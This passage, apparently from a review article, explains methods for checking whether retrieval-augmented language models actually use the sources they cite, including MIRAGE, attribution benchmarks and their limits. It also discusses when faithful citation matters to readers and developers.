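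*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose citations. It first compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without the documents, and marks the token as dependent on the context if the prediction changes a lot. For each marked token, it then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the most influential words in the documents. It cites the documents that contain those words. In the bridge answer, it might mark "1931", trace it to the same number in passage A, and cite that passage.

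On short factual answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time without any labelled examples and 86.7% after calibration on 142 of them. An entailment classifier working on English translations agreed 84.2% of the time. On ELI5, MIRAGE's citations had a higher F1 than the models' own inline citations, at 45.6 versus 30.6 for one model and 27.6 versus 26.0 for another. The human labels and F1 scores measure whether the sources support the answers, so they don't test Qi and colleagues' argument that a method based on the model's own calculations is more faithful by nature. MIRAGE also needs access to the model's weights, so outside users can't apply it to most commercial models.

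Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims they had labelled by changing facts. They scored each method by how often it put a claim from memory and a claim from the passages in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing predictions at the disputed word with and without the context, which is close to MIRAGE's first step, averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues judged even this too inaccurate for flagging individual claims.

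These methods can't fully separate what a model learned in training from what it took from a source. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training will probably answer "Berlin" with or without the document, so removing the document changes little even if the model took the answer from it. A removal test can therefore show that a source was necessary, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the source.

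Documents that a model doesn't cite can also influence its answer. In *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered a question about the nationality of two film-makers and cited the two right documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and some of those changes may have been trivial.

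### When a reader needs faithfulness

Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true usually just needs a source that supports it. If a reliable document says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it confirms the answer whether or not the model used it. A source found separately can even be better confirmation than one the model merely repeated, so Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that a passage the model didn't use lacks confirmatory power. However, the citing step may look only for passages that agree with the answer. If it cites one passage that dates an event to 1932 and ignores three that date it to 1931, the reader sees a supported claim and no sign of the dispute. A search for contrary evidence could reveal the dispute, but a faithful citation might not.

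Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. This would be more honest about where the claim came from, but readers would lose a document they could use to check the claim. A system could instead keep the document and label it as supporting evidence found afterwards.

Faithfulness matters more when readers can't judge the source. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical questions as examples, because the documents are complex and what a model learned in training can affect how it presents them. A patient who sees a citation to a treatment guideline may assume that the advice came from the guideline. If the advice came from the model's training instead, a matching sentence in the guideline doesn't show that the advice reflects the exceptions on the next page.

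Whether the model used the source also matters to people who maintain these systems. If a hospital replaces an outdated guideline, the answers need to change, but a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice while citing the new document. A developer tracing an error or a malicious instruction needs to know which text influenced the output, even if that text supports nothing in the answer.
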